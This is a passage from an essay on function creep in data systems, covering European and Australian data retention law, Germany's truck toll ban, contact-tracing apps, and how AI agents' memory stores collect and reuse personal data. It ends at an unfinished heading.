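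Police use facial recognition with ordinary security cameras mainly after an event, when they compare a face from stored footage with custody photographs. The camera's owner may have installed it years before such a search was possible. Stored recordings can gain new uses because they contain more information than anyone could extract when they were made. The same is true of the conversations an AI agent keeps.

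Danish police began using their DNA database against burglary after the method of analysis improved. Parliament created the database in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder and rape, and in six years of debate nobody mentioned burglary. The older method needed a visible amount of blood or semen, which burglars rarely leave, but the new one worked on the saliva on a cigarette butt. Police on the island of Bornholm noticed that although the law barred them from registering known burglars, it let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, recount that one early match led to a man facing 44 counts of burglary and theft. By 2004 unidentified burglary traces outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let police register burglars.

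Bøge and Lauritsen stress that the technique did not do this alone. It also took officers with a burglary problem and a gap in the law. Still, a later technique can only find what is in the data an organisation has kept. In 2019 San Diego's streetlights could not read plates or recognise faces. Better software could have searched the stored video, but there was never more than five days' worth. London's police were allowed to keep plate readings for two years. No software can find a driver's face in a list of plates and times, but future software might find one in the images that the 2022 decision added.

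## Retained phone records and the widening list of who may ask

Telephone companies keep records of calls so that they can bill for them. These records are metadata, which show who called whom, when, for how long and roughly where a mobile phone was, but not what people said. For internet use, the basic item is the IP address, a number that a provider assigns to a customer's connection and that websites can see. Metadata can reveal a lot. If the woman with epilepsy phones a neurology clinic, then her brother, then the driving licence office, someone who sees only the list of calls could make a good guess at her diagnosis.

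A company that keeps call records for billing can delete them once the customer has paid, and a 2002 EU directive generally required this. A retention law makes companies keep everyone's records in case an investigator wants them later, though most of these people are not suspected of anything. Once the records are kept, other officials realise they would find them useful too, and requesting a record costs far less than sending someone to watch a house.

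The use of retained phone records can widen because more agencies get permission to request them, or because less serious offences come to justify a request. Companies may also have to keep more data, or keep it for longer. A safeguard against one of these changes may not prevent the others. A short list of authorised agencies, for example, won't stop the police on that list from using the records to pursue petty offences.

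### The EU directive and its annulment

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. As Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* recounts, phone and internet companies had to keep records for between six months and two years, covering the source, destination, time, length and type of each communication, and the location of mobile phones. The records were meant for investigating and prosecuting serious crime, but each country could decide what counted as serious. When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2011, it found that eight member states allowed the data to be used for purposes beyond serious crime, some of them for all criminal offences.

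In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but found the directive disproportionate, meaning that it intruded on people's privacy more than its aim required. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. It set no objective test for which officials could see the data, and it didn't require a court or independent body to approve their requests. It also gave no criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years.

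Many countries kept their national retention laws anyway. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) the court ruled that governments could not make companies retain everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. They could require targeted retention, for example of data about particular suspects or places, but only to fight serious crime. A court or independent body had to approve access first, except in urgent cases.

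In October 2020 the court ranked these rules in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case brought by the French digital rights group of that name.

| Aim | What companies may have to keep about everyone |
|---|---|
| Protecting national security from a serious present or foreseeable threat | Traffic and location data, for a limited time |
| Fighting serious crime | IP addresses, for a limited time; other traffic and location data only if targeted |
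| Fighting any crime | Subscribers' identities |

*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), describes a form of purpose limitation that ranks aims by importance. Officials may use retained data only for the original aim or a more important one. For example, they may use records kept to fight serious crime to help stop a terrorist attack, but they may not use records kept to fight terrorism to help solve a burglary.

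The ranking gives governments a reason to present their aims as more serious than they are. France relies on national security to retain everyone's data, and one legal scholar cited in the briefing complains that the French public prosecutor has affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994. France also appears to let investigators freeze some of this data and then use it in ordinary criminal cases, a lower-ranked aim. France's highest courts have accepted this broad reading of national security, but lawyers still dispute whether it complies with the CJEU's rulings.

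Retention periods have grown too. Italy generally keeps telephone traffic data for 24 months, but for investigations of terrorism and organised crime the period is in effect six years. Companies can't know in advance which customers will be investigated for these crimes, so they keep everyone's data for the longer period. Italy's data protection authority called this disproportionate. The Court of Cassation upheld the longer period, partly because judges control access to the data.

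### From terrorism to film downloads

France's Hadopi system, created in 2009, uses IP addresses to discourage people from sharing copyrighted films and music. Agents for the copyright holders join file-sharing networks and record the IP addresses of people offering their works. They pass the addresses to a public authority, which asks internet providers for the customers' names and then sends warnings. If the agents keep reporting a customer's connection, the authority can refer the case to prosecutors. The usual offence is failing to secure one's internet connection, which carries a maximum fine of €1,500 and is far less serious than the crimes the 2006 directive was meant to address.

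The CJEU allowed this use in April 2024, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*. It had previously treated the general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference with privacy, because someone could combine them with other data to work out what a person did online. It now held that the interference need not be serious if the law requires providers to keep a "genuinely watertight separation" between customers' identities, IP addresses and other traffic data. The authority can then learn who was using one address at one moment, without seeing what else that customer did. Repeated requests about the same person could still expose their tastes through the titles they shared, so the court required independent review before the authority links the person to those titles at the final stage.

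La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) argues that the court "considerably watered down its previous case law". A commentary in eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* agrees that the judges partly departed from their strict approach, though other lawyers see a refinement of the old rule or a decision confined to its facts. The court's reasoning makes sense if the separation holds, since a name and address reveal little on their own. But the more revealing data still exist, so the protection depends on the provider's systems and on later governments keeping the rules in place.

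The exception may soon grow. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar has proposed extending the same reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's September press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His advice does not bind the court. He would still strike down much of the Belgian law at issue, because it doesn't require real separation and leaves providers too much say over what to keep. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already warned against stretching the 2024 ruling this way. The board has a good case, because a month of a phone's locations shows where its owner sleeps and works, even if the owner's name is in another database.

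### Australian councils and an older law

Australia's parliament passed a law in March 2015 that makes telecoms companies keep customers' metadata for two years. The government said that about 20 law enforcement agencies would have access, and the eventual list had 22. But the law left open another, existing way to get the data. Section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997 lets a company disclose information when another law requires or authorises it, and many Australian public bodies have legal powers to demand information.

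In 2018 the Communications Alliance, which represents the telecoms industry, revealed that local councils were among more than 80 other agencies requesting metadata, according to InnovationAus. iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* puts the number above 100. Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime* includes among them a taxi regulator and the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity whose inspectors enforce cruelty laws.

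Some of these bodies may have had good reasons to ask: a council trying to find out who dumped asbestos in a park, for example, could reasonably want the name behind a phone number. But the government had presented retention as a way to fight serious crime and protect national security, with a short list of users. This fits Koops's definition of function creep well, because the list gave people reason to think the question of access was settled.

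Parliament's intelligence and security committee reviewed the scheme in 2020. Its chair, Andrew Hastie (2020), read out a passage of the report explaining that a wide range of agencies could use the older law to get the scheme's data after the two years had passed, if the company still had it. A company that was slow to delete the data could therefore end up giving it to more agencies than the scheme allowed.

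The committee also found it "disconcerting" that thousands of officers within the approved agencies could authorise access. A list of approved agencies gives no protection against misuse by an officer who works for one of them. EFF's *Submission to the European Commission’s Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) cites the case of an Irish police officer who obtained an ex-partner's phone records.

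The committee wanted to keep retention, which it said gave investigators critical help. Its 22 recommendations, which both main parties supported, included authorising fewer officers, keeping better records and repealing section 280(1)(b). The government of the day never responded, according to Mark Dreyfus, Attorney-General in the next government. His government accepted most of the recommendations in February 2023, nearly eight years after the retention law passed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2023) noted that the government still had to implement the changes.

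### British councils and the magistrates

Britain openly added councils to the list of bodies that could obtain phone records. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 at first gave access to metadata, which British law calls communications data, mainly to the police, the intelligence services and the customs and tax authorities. In 2002 ministers proposed adding councils and many other public bodies. They withdrew the plan after critics called it a "snooper's charter", then won approval for a narrower version in 2003. To prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, councils could get subscribers' details and itemised bills, but not a phone's location.

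Councils used the power sparingly, often to trace rogue traders. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, who oversaw the system, counted 2,130 council requests in 2011, less than half a per cent of the national total of 494,078. The best-known scandal involved a different power in the same act. In 2008 Poole council had staff follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area.

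Cases like this helped persuade the government to require magistrates' approval. Until 2012 a senior council official could approve a colleague's request for phone records. From that November, councils in England and Wales also had to convince a magistrate that each request was necessary and proportionate. Councils complained about the extra time and cost. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, recommended in *A Question of Trust* (2015) that Britain drop the magistrates and rely on senior officials, with specialists at the National Anti-Fraud Network checking requests first. Specialists who see such requests every day may well be better than a magistrate at spotting an excessive one.

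After the *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* ruling, Britain moved to independent approval for most requests, including those from the police. In 2019 the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, a specialist body outside the councils, replaced magistrates in reviewing council requests. The new rules raised the crime threshold, generally reserving the more revealing records for crimes that can carry at least a year in prison. For those crimes, however, councils can now get location data that the old law denied them.

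### Do the records solve crimes?

The investigators' argument is most convincing when an IP address is the only lead. Suppose someone uploads images of child abuse and the website reports the address to the police. If the internet provider has already deleted its record of who used it, the investigation may end there. osna.fm's *Germany Calls for National IP Address Retention After EU Chat Control Fails* quotes a representative of the German judges' association, who says that IP addresses are the only lead, and the fastest one, in many such cases. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests for it arrive.

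It is much harder to find out how often this matters. A 2020 study for the Commission asked law enforcement agencies how many cases had depended on metadata, but the agencies couldn't supply reliable figures. The Commission's claim that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, which Agence Europe's *Lawful access to data by law enforcement authorities* repeats, doesn't show how many depend on metadata, because electronic evidence also includes messages, photographs and the contents of seized phones.

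Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study that compares crime rates in 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Crime fell after countries introduced retention, though the effect took at least a year to appear and then grew with time. This is better evidence than detectives' anecdotes, but it supports a different argument, because the fall seems to have come from deterrence, as people thought they might be watched, and not from more arrests and prosecutions. Governments also don't adopt retention laws at random, so other changes in policing could explain part of the result.

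In 2011, about 90% of the retained data that police requested were no more than six months old, and about 70% were no more than three months old. eco, a German internet industry association that opposes retention, cites the federal police as saying that IP addresses add little after three or four weeks. Some police forces reply that fraud, cybercrime and child abuse often come to light much later. That may justify keeping certain records longer, but these figures are a weak basis for keeping everyone's call records for two years, let alone six.

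European judges have ruled on data retention without waiting for better statistics. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights admitted that no empirical data had demonstrated the value of tracing telecoms traffic, but said it had "no doubt" that this could be of considerable importance. The CJEU also accepts that the records can be useful, but asks whether investigators could get enough of the benefit with less intrusion. Counting solved cases can't settle that, since almost any large store of personal data would help solve some crimes. A French Senate report doubted some critics' claim that the judges don't understand police work, because around 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the court in its main retention cases.

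Opponents of general retention usually propose a "quick freeze", in which investigators order a company to preserve particular data once they suspect a crime. This avoids building a store of everyone's records, and most EU countries allow some form of it. But it can only preserve what the company still has. For the uploaded images, there may be nothing left to freeze by the time the police learn of the address.

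### Plans for new EU rules

The Commission has been considering a replacement for the 2006 directive. In 2025 it announced an impact assessment and said a proposal could follow by mid-2026. In July 2026 González Vidal and Mildebrath reported that the assessment had still not appeared and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. Most governments would like companies to keep data for about a year, and for at least six months.

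Many governments also want the rules to cover internet messaging. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* reports that the rules might also reach file sharing, cloud storage and virtual private networks, which hide a user's IP address from websites. This would extend retention well beyond the telephone companies of 2006, and cloud storage is one of the services people now connect to AI agents. Some providers would have to start collecting metadata they now avoid. The messaging service Signal, for example, has a feature that hides the sender's identity from Signal itself.

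Germany has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010 and is considering a much narrower law. In April 2026, its government notified the Commission of a bill that would make internet access providers store IP addresses for three months, with a quick freeze for certain other traffic and location data. The bill is closer to what the evidence on the age of requests supports. It was still before the Bundestag on 16 November, when Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) called on members to reject the storage of IP addresses and rely on the quick freeze alone.

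## Why some systems kept to their purpose and others did not

Most of the systems described above gained uses that their founders had ruled out or never considered, but a few kept to their original purpose. German police have wanted the records of the country's truck toll for two decades and still have no legal access to them. Britain built a national identity register and then destroyed it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, police obtained contact records from some tracing apps, but other apps had none for them to request. These exceptions help show which causes of drift matter, because a cause that was just as strong in a system that kept to its purpose can't be the whole explanation.

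### Five causes of drift

Reusing data costs much less than collecting them, so many uses that could never justify collection can justify reuse. Suppose a camera network costs £20 million to build and £200,000 to share with the police. The police would build it themselves only if the plate readings were worth more than £20 million to them, but they would ask for access if the readings were worth more than £200,000. Saving money was the official reason for giving London's police the congestion-charge cameras in 2015. The people in the records also lose privacy, and that loss doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

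A crisis makes it riskier for officials to refuse access to data. If a minister denies the police access and a bomb then goes off, journalists will ask about the refusal, but nobody gets much blame for granting access that turns out to be useless. Exceptions are therefore easy to grant after an attack, as in London in 2007, and hard to withdraw, since whoever withdrew one would be blamed for the next attack. Koops relates function creep to this ratchet effect, among other ideas.

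Open-ended legal wording lets the use of data change without a new vote. Lawmakers approve a broad phrase with familiar uses in mind, and officials or companies later apply it to other uses. Section 57 of India's Aadhaar Act worked this way for private companies, as did the old telecoms law that gave Australian councils access to phone records.

New methods of analysis let an organisation learn more from data it already holds, while its permission to hold the data stays the same. This is how Denmark's DNA database became useful against burglary.

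The operator may also gain from the new use. Flock's licence plate readers are more useful to a police department if they come with access to other departments' cameras, so wide sharing helps Flock sell them. Such an operator can promote the new use every year, and residents who object have to organise again each time.

### Is drift automatic?

Technological determinism holds that technology spreads by its own logic and that people mostly adjust to it. Bøge and Lauritsen trace this view to the French thinker Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argued that technology augments itself because each technique creates problems and openings that call for further techniques, with little real human choice. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit their tools.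 For example, a police force with a DNA database may come to think that a proper burglary investigation is one that looks for DNA. Calling Winner a determinist is a little unfair, though, because he later described people as sleepwalking through technological change, which implies that they could become aware of it and make deliberate choices.

In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) studied Norway's DNA database, which the country had expanded considerably the year before. They put more weight on the people who use a system. In Bøge and Lauritsen's summary, they argue that users are creative, that the technology is open to more than one interpretation, and that its presence shifts the "moral terrain". Once a DNA database has helped catch a few murderers, people stop asking whether the state should keep anyone's genetic profile and start asking why it shouldn't be used to catch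 burglars too. Dahl and Sætnan also asked what safeguards would make function creep governable, a question that would be pointless if creep were automatic.

Bøge and Lauritsen go further. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, they think a technology has no momentum of its own, whereas determinists assume it is already in motion and so only need to explain what stops it. For Bøge and Lauritsen, every new use needs someone to take the technology up and make it fit with the law, the equipment and other people's interests. Police in Copenhagen, for example, took the method that Bornholm's officers had used against burglars and used it against drug dealers. They gathered cigarette butts during raids on hash markets to link dealers to the stalls they had abandoned.

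Attempts to connect separate systems can also fail. In 2005 seven European countries agreed in Prüm, Germany, to let their police search one another's DNA databases, and in 2008 the EU adopted much of the plan as law. Any force would be able to send a profile to another country and learn within 15 minutes whether it matched. The network was due by August 2011, but some countries had no DNA database, and others had software that was incompatible with other countries' systems.

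Countries also recorded different sets of genetic markers. Two profiles are more likely to match by chance when few markers are recorded in both, and joining the databases greatly increased the number of comparisons. If chance matches occurred once in ten million comparisons, checking 100,000 crime-scene traces against a million people would produce about 10,000 chance matches. Geneticists first had to agree on a larger common set of markers. Denmark was still not fully connected when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017.

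The Prüm case is hard for strict determinism to explain, because powerful governments wanted the change and it still took many years. But it doesn't show that drift is easy to stop, since the obstacles were mostly technical, governments worked through them, and in 2024 the EU extended the system to facial images. Latour's approach also has a weakness, because it can explain any outcome afterwards by whether the interests fitted together. Predicting whether a use will spread requires knowing which obstacles last.

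### Germany's truck tolls

Germany has charged trucks for using its motorways since January 2005. A unit in the cab finds the truck's position by satellite and reports to the operator, Toll Collect. The company records the number plate, the route, and the time and place of payment, and roadside checks can add a photograph and the driver's name. A detective could use these records to reconstruct a truck's movements.

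The original toll law of 2002 already limited the data to charging and enforcing the toll. In August 2003, before charging had begun, a local court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen container truck. It read the limit narrowly in light of general rules on obtaining telecoms data. The federal data protection commissioner then suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law.

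*Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains why the extra sentence mattered. Germany's general data protection act allowed public bodies to reuse data to prosecute crimes, and the code of criminal procedure gave investigators broad powers to gather evidence. But German courts let specific laws override general ones and later laws override earlier ones, so the new sentence stopped authorities from relying on either law to use toll data in prosecutions. Australia's parliament listed the agencies that could see retained phone records but did not block access under other laws.

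Several killings put the ban under pressure. In 2005 a truck driver killed someone with his truck, and prosecutors could not consult the toll records. The research service concluded that the ban was constitutional because nothing suggested that the records were the only way to solve the case. It thought the ban would be constitutionally doubtful if the records were ever the only way to solve a capital crime, because the state also has a duty to protect people by prosecuting crime. It suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law closer to the general rules.

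The German government tried to open the data for specific law enforcement purposes. The police union Gewerkschaft der Polizei supported the plan in *GdP begrüßt Pläne der Bundesregierung* (2006). A written answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2007) confirms that the Interior Ministry was drafting a bill to allow this use, but the ban was still in place ten years later.

Germany's ban on giving toll data to criminal investigators faced its hardest test in 2017. Police investigating the murders of a jogger in Endingen, in south-west Germany, and a student in Kufstein, Austria, found their suspect, a truck driver, through Austrian toll records, according to stol.it's *3 Jahre nach Mord in Kufstein*. A German court later convicted him of the Endingen murder. Thomas Strobl, the interior minister of Baden-Württemberg, where the jogger died, called for investigators to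 be given German toll data and said that data protection must not become an accomplice to capital crimes. His challenge was fair, because a ban like Germany's will sometimes keep police from finding a murderer.

The state's data protection commissioner, Stefan Brink, replied in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017). He granted that more data could make people safer, but said parliament had adopted the strict limit only after the federal government expressly assured it that the data would not be used for policing. He said anyone who wanted to change that promise should take it up with parliament and the government. DW's *Traceable on the autobahn?* (2017) reports that state justice ministers disagreed over a narrower proposal, which would have required a judge's approval and covered only the most serious crimes. One opponent, Herbert Mertin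 of Rhineland-Palatinate, also cited the promise.

The police still have no access to the toll data, but the data have gained other uses. SPD-Fraktion's *Erfolg im Kampf gegen Sozialdumping und unfairen Wettbewerb auf der Straße* (2021) announced that the Social Democrats had won the use of toll data against cabotage fraud, in which foreign hauliers carry more loads inside Germany than EU rules allow. The German hauliers' association wants to go further and let inspectors use the data without specific grounds. It sent this request to members of parliament and the transport ministry in August 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026). The amendment that followed, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), gave toll inspectors more data but did not grant the hauliers' request or give the police access.

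The operator, Toll Collect, has also found modest secondary uses for the data. Its *Data protection* said that the company used all data exclusively for billing and that investigators had no access for any purpose. The claim about billing is no longer accurate, because a longer privacy notice from Toll Collect also lists statistics, traffic management and road safety, mostly with names removed or replaced by codes. The company may also test its computer systems on personal data, after checking that this is compatible with the original purpose, and it trains document-reading software on vehicle papers that the software misread.

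Two of the five causes of drift were strongly present in the German toll system, since reusing the data would have taken little effort and each killing created a small crisis. The system lacked loose wording, and Toll Collect had nothing obvious to gain from police searches. The record fits Dahl and Sætnan's account better than Ellul's. Officials kept trying to open the data, as a determinist would expect, but the result depended on a particular sentence, a promise that opponents could quote, and commissioners whose job was to remind officials of it.

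### Registers that Britain destroyed

Britain's Identity Cards Act 2006 set up a National Identity Register to hold people's names, addresses, photographs and fingerprints. Its purposes were broad from the start, including national security, crime, immigration control and public services, so the register could serve many uses without departing from them. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both opposed the register, formed a coalition in May 2010 and repealed the act that December. The new law cancelled the cards and required the register to be destroyed within two months. In February 2011 contractors shredded about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes.

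Only about 15,000 people had bought a British identity card, for £30 each. No bank, employer or benefits office depended on the register, so abolishing it disrupted very little. The US government could not drop the Social Security number without rebuilding much of its own administration. Shredding the register also went further than the repeal of Britain's wartime cards in 1952, after which the health service kept using the old numbers. But the government kept biometric residence permits for foreigners, who had less political influence than the citizens with cards. Repeal also doesn't bind later governments, and in September 2025 a new one announced a national digital identity scheme.

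The same coalition cut back a system that the police did depend on. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* describes the destruction of about 7,753,000 biological samples linked to the national DNA database, which a minister reported to Parliament in December 2012. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people whom no court had convicted. Police kept the database and the profiles of convicted people, so they lost much less than the number of samples suggests. Even so, the English and Welsh database became an example of reversal within four years of Dahl and Sætnan's 2009 suggestion that it might indicate where other countries were heading.

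### Contact-tracing apps

The pandemic was close to a natural experiment because, within about a year, many governments launched apps for the same purpose and under the same pressure, but with different designs and laws.

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded identifiers by Bluetooth and stored those they received for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry could collect the identifiers from that user's phone and turn them into other people's phone numbers, because it held the key. Ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, and the government acknowledged that they had already done so in a murder case.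 After an outcry, a law passed in February limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

The promise in Singapore failed because a general power to obtain evidence already existed, and a minister's assurance did not override it. Germany's parliament had closed the same gap in 2004.

Germany's Luca app let people check in at restaurants and events with their contact details. A central server stored the visits encrypted, and decrypting them required keys from both the venue and the local health office. The law also forbade any use except contact tracing. In November 2021 a man died from a fall after leaving a pub in Mainz. Police wanted witnesses, so the health office triggered the contact-tracing procedure for an infection that had not happened, the pub released its data, and investigators contacted 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis and apologised.

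Luca's data reached the police despite a strict legal ban and good encryption that worked as designed. The encryption protected guests only as long as the two keyholders, the health office and the pub, did not decrypt the data together for the wrong reason. The health office's request looked routine to the pub.

Apple and Google released a different design in May 2020. Each phone creates a new random key every day and derives from it a series of codes that change every ten to twenty minutes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for two weeks. A user who tests positive can choose to upload her own daily keys, but not the codes her phone has received from others. Every other phone downloads the uploaded keys, recalculates the codes and checks whether it has received any of them. Because the matching takes place on the phones, the server has no list of who met whom, and a police officer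 with a warrant for its data would get a list of random numbers.

The design had gaps. Police could still seize a phone, and in 2021 researchers at the company AppCensus found that Android wrote some of the codes to a system log that certain preinstalled apps could read. Another drawback was that health authorities could not use the system to map outbreaks. Apple and Google, which controlled the system, held it to its purpose even against a government, though nobody had elected them to do so. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload the list of places they had visited.

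Countries that chose the Apple and Google design may already have been more careful about privacy, so a comparison within Germany is better. The official Corona-Warn-App used that design and Luca did not, but both operated under the same police and courts. No case like the one in Mainz has come to light for the official app. However, the two apps also recorded different data, and a guest list with phone numbers is more useful to a detective than anonymous Bluetooth contacts would be, even if those were stored centrally.

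Australia's Covid apps allow a similar comparison of legal protections. The national app, COVIDSafe, stored uploaded contacts centrally, but an order made before the launch, and then an act of parliament, made other uses a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies found that they had incidentally collected some of the data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. Western Australia's check-in app had no such ban at first. Police obtained its records for two serious investigations, including one into a murder, and the state did not outlaw this until June 2021.

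### Cases nobody counted

These comparisons rest on a handful of systems, which scholars and journalists noticed because something happened to them. Bøge and Lauritsen complained in 2017 that there had been few empirical studies of surveillance creep, and most of those that exist start from a system that changed. No one has established what share of all systems drift. Someone who has read about 20 that did can't tell whether they came from a group of 25, which would make drift common, or of 20,000, which would make it rare.

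Studying only the systems that changed also makes it hard to identify causes. Reuse was easy in nearly every case of creep, but it is easy with almost any database, including thousands that may never have changed use. Even the systems in this section that kept to their purpose are a poor sample. Germany's toll system became well known because politicians kept trying to open its data to other uses, and a system that nobody tried to open would have attracted no attention.

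Other errors make drift look rarer than it is. Secret changes of use go uncounted, and a young system may not have had time to drift. Whether a system kept to its purpose also depends on what counts as drift. Germany's toll system did if drift means police access, but not if it means any use beyond the toll.

Better evidence could come from the notices that the US Privacy Act requires federal agencies to publish for each system of records, which include the system's intended routine uses. A researcher could take a random sample of notices from 1990 and follow those systems forward, whether or not anyone had complained about them. This would miss uses the agencies did not declare, but it would give a first estimate of how often declared purposes expand.

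Until someone does this, the conditions below are patterns from a small and uneven set of cases. The rows on stored data and legal wording have the best support because the pandemic apps allow some comparison between systems of the same age and purpose.

| Condition | Favoured drift | Favoured restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Data available to request | Central records linked to people (TraceTogether) | No central contact list (Apple and Google) |
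| Legal wording | General powers still apply (Australian phone records) | A ban that overrides other laws (German toll) |
| How a new use begins | Officials arrange it among themselves (Luca in Mainz) | Parliament has to vote (German toll) |
| Operator's interest | Wider use helps sales (Flock) | Little to gain from police use (Toll Collect) |
| Dependence on the system | Many services need it (Social Security number) | Few people use it yet (British identity cards) |

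## How agents collect and keep personal data through memory and connectors

An AI agent becomes more useful as it keeps more personal data. If it remembers that a woman has epilepsy, which clinic she attends and that she works on Tuesdays, it can book her next appointment without asking her anything. The company that runs the agent usually keeps these details on its own servers under her account, which links them to her. Singapore's government could link its contact-tracing records to people in much the same way, which is why the police could get data from the app. Apple and Google's contact-tracing system, by contrast, had no central list for the police to ask for.

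### From a referral letter to a memory

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its developers set its parameters during training, and after that the only new information it can use is the text it is given, called its context. To remember anything between sessions, an agent therefore needs a store outside the model, plus software that writes to the store and reads from it.

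*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of an agent's memory software into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation begins when a session produces something new, such as a user's message or a document the agent has opened. The software picks out what may be useful later and usually leaves the rest. After booking a medical appointment, for example, it might reduce a two-page referral letter to "Has epilepsy, sees a neurologist at the Northside clinic". The test for saving information is whether it could be useful in future, and a diagnosis could be useful for nearly anything. Purpose limitation would apply a much narrower test, which is whether the agent still needs the diagnosis for the appointment.

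Many systems also compute an embedding of each entry, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a later search for "seizures" can find an entry that mentions only epilepsy. Converting text to an embedding doesn't make it anonymous, because researchers have reconstructed short passages almost word for word from their embeddings alone.

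In the evolution stage, the software fits new entries in with old ones. It may merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete entries that seem useless. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) reports that many systems do little of this and simply add each new entry. In these systems, if a project deadline moves from 15 March to 20 April, both dates stay in the memory and a search may return the old one. Mem0, a system that breaks conversations into single facts, overwrites an old fact when a new one contradicts it. Zep, which stores facts as links in a network, marks the old link as out of date but keeps it as history.

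This matters for medical records because diagnoses change. If the woman's neurologist later decides that she had fainting spells, not epilepsy, a memory that only adds entries would contain both diagnoses, and the agent might act on either.

When the store fills up, many systems delete the oldest entries first. In Orogat's example, an agent loses the project deadline but keeps a chat about lunch. So the woman's diagnosis might disappear early because she talks to her agent a lot, or stay for years because she doesn't, regardless of whether the appointment is over.

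Retrieval happens when the user asks for something new. Hu and colleagues write it as *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*), where *M* is everything in the memory, *o* is what the agent currently observes, *Q* is the current task and *m* is the selection of entries given to the model. The inputs do not include the task for which the agent first collected an entry. A developer could store that task as a label inside *M*, but the scheme does not require this.

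Suppose the woman asks her agent six months later to find cheaper car insurance. A good search of its memory will find the entry about epilepsy, because epilepsy is relevant to driving and risk, and the agent might mention it when requesting quotes. She may have to tell an insurer about her condition before she buys a policy, but she would expect to do that herself, and not while she was only comparing prices. Better search makes this problem worse, because the most relevant entry for a new task will often be one the agent collected for an earlier task.

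### Facts, transcripts, profiles and shared memories

The entry about epilepsy is a saved fact, a short statement that users can often read and delete on a settings page. Many assistants can also search a user's chat history, which includes everything the software did not save as a fact. A user who reads through a list of 30 saved facts may be seeing only a small part of what the agent can look up.

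An inferred profile is a set of conclusions about the user that she may never have stated. For example, an agent might conclude from her receipts that she worries about money. Such conclusions are derived data, meaning data made from the original data, and they can be wrong without her knowing they exist.

Several agents can also share one memory. If a scheduling agent saves the diagnosis there, a shopping agent can use it without ever having had access to her email. Even if she gave the shopping agent very narrow permission, the shared memory gives it part of what the scheduling agent could see.

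Agents also keep lessons from earlier tasks, which Hu and colleagues call experiential memory and distinguish from factual memory. After a few bookings, an agent might record that it should offer the woman only late-morning appointments because her seizure medicine makes her sleepy. Deleting "has epilepsy" from the saved facts would leave that lesson in place. If the company trains a model on her conversations, the diagnosis may also influence the model's parameters, where there is no entry to look up.

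Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, trace how information about a medical restriction spreads when an agent makes a booking. The company hosting the agent can observe that it consulted its memory, the booking service sees which time it chose, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. They argue for protecting the fact wherever it ends up, because protecting a single record leaves other copies unprotected.

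Copying a fact into several records weakens the protection that differential privacy gives it. Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that its results reveal little about any one record. In its simplest form, it guarantees that changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If the same fact appears in *k* records, the general guarantee for that fact weakens to e^(*k*ε). With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.6 for one record, but about 20 for a diagnosis that appears in six. Designers can plan for the whole group of records from the start, but they need to know how many records contain the fact.

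### What deletion reaches

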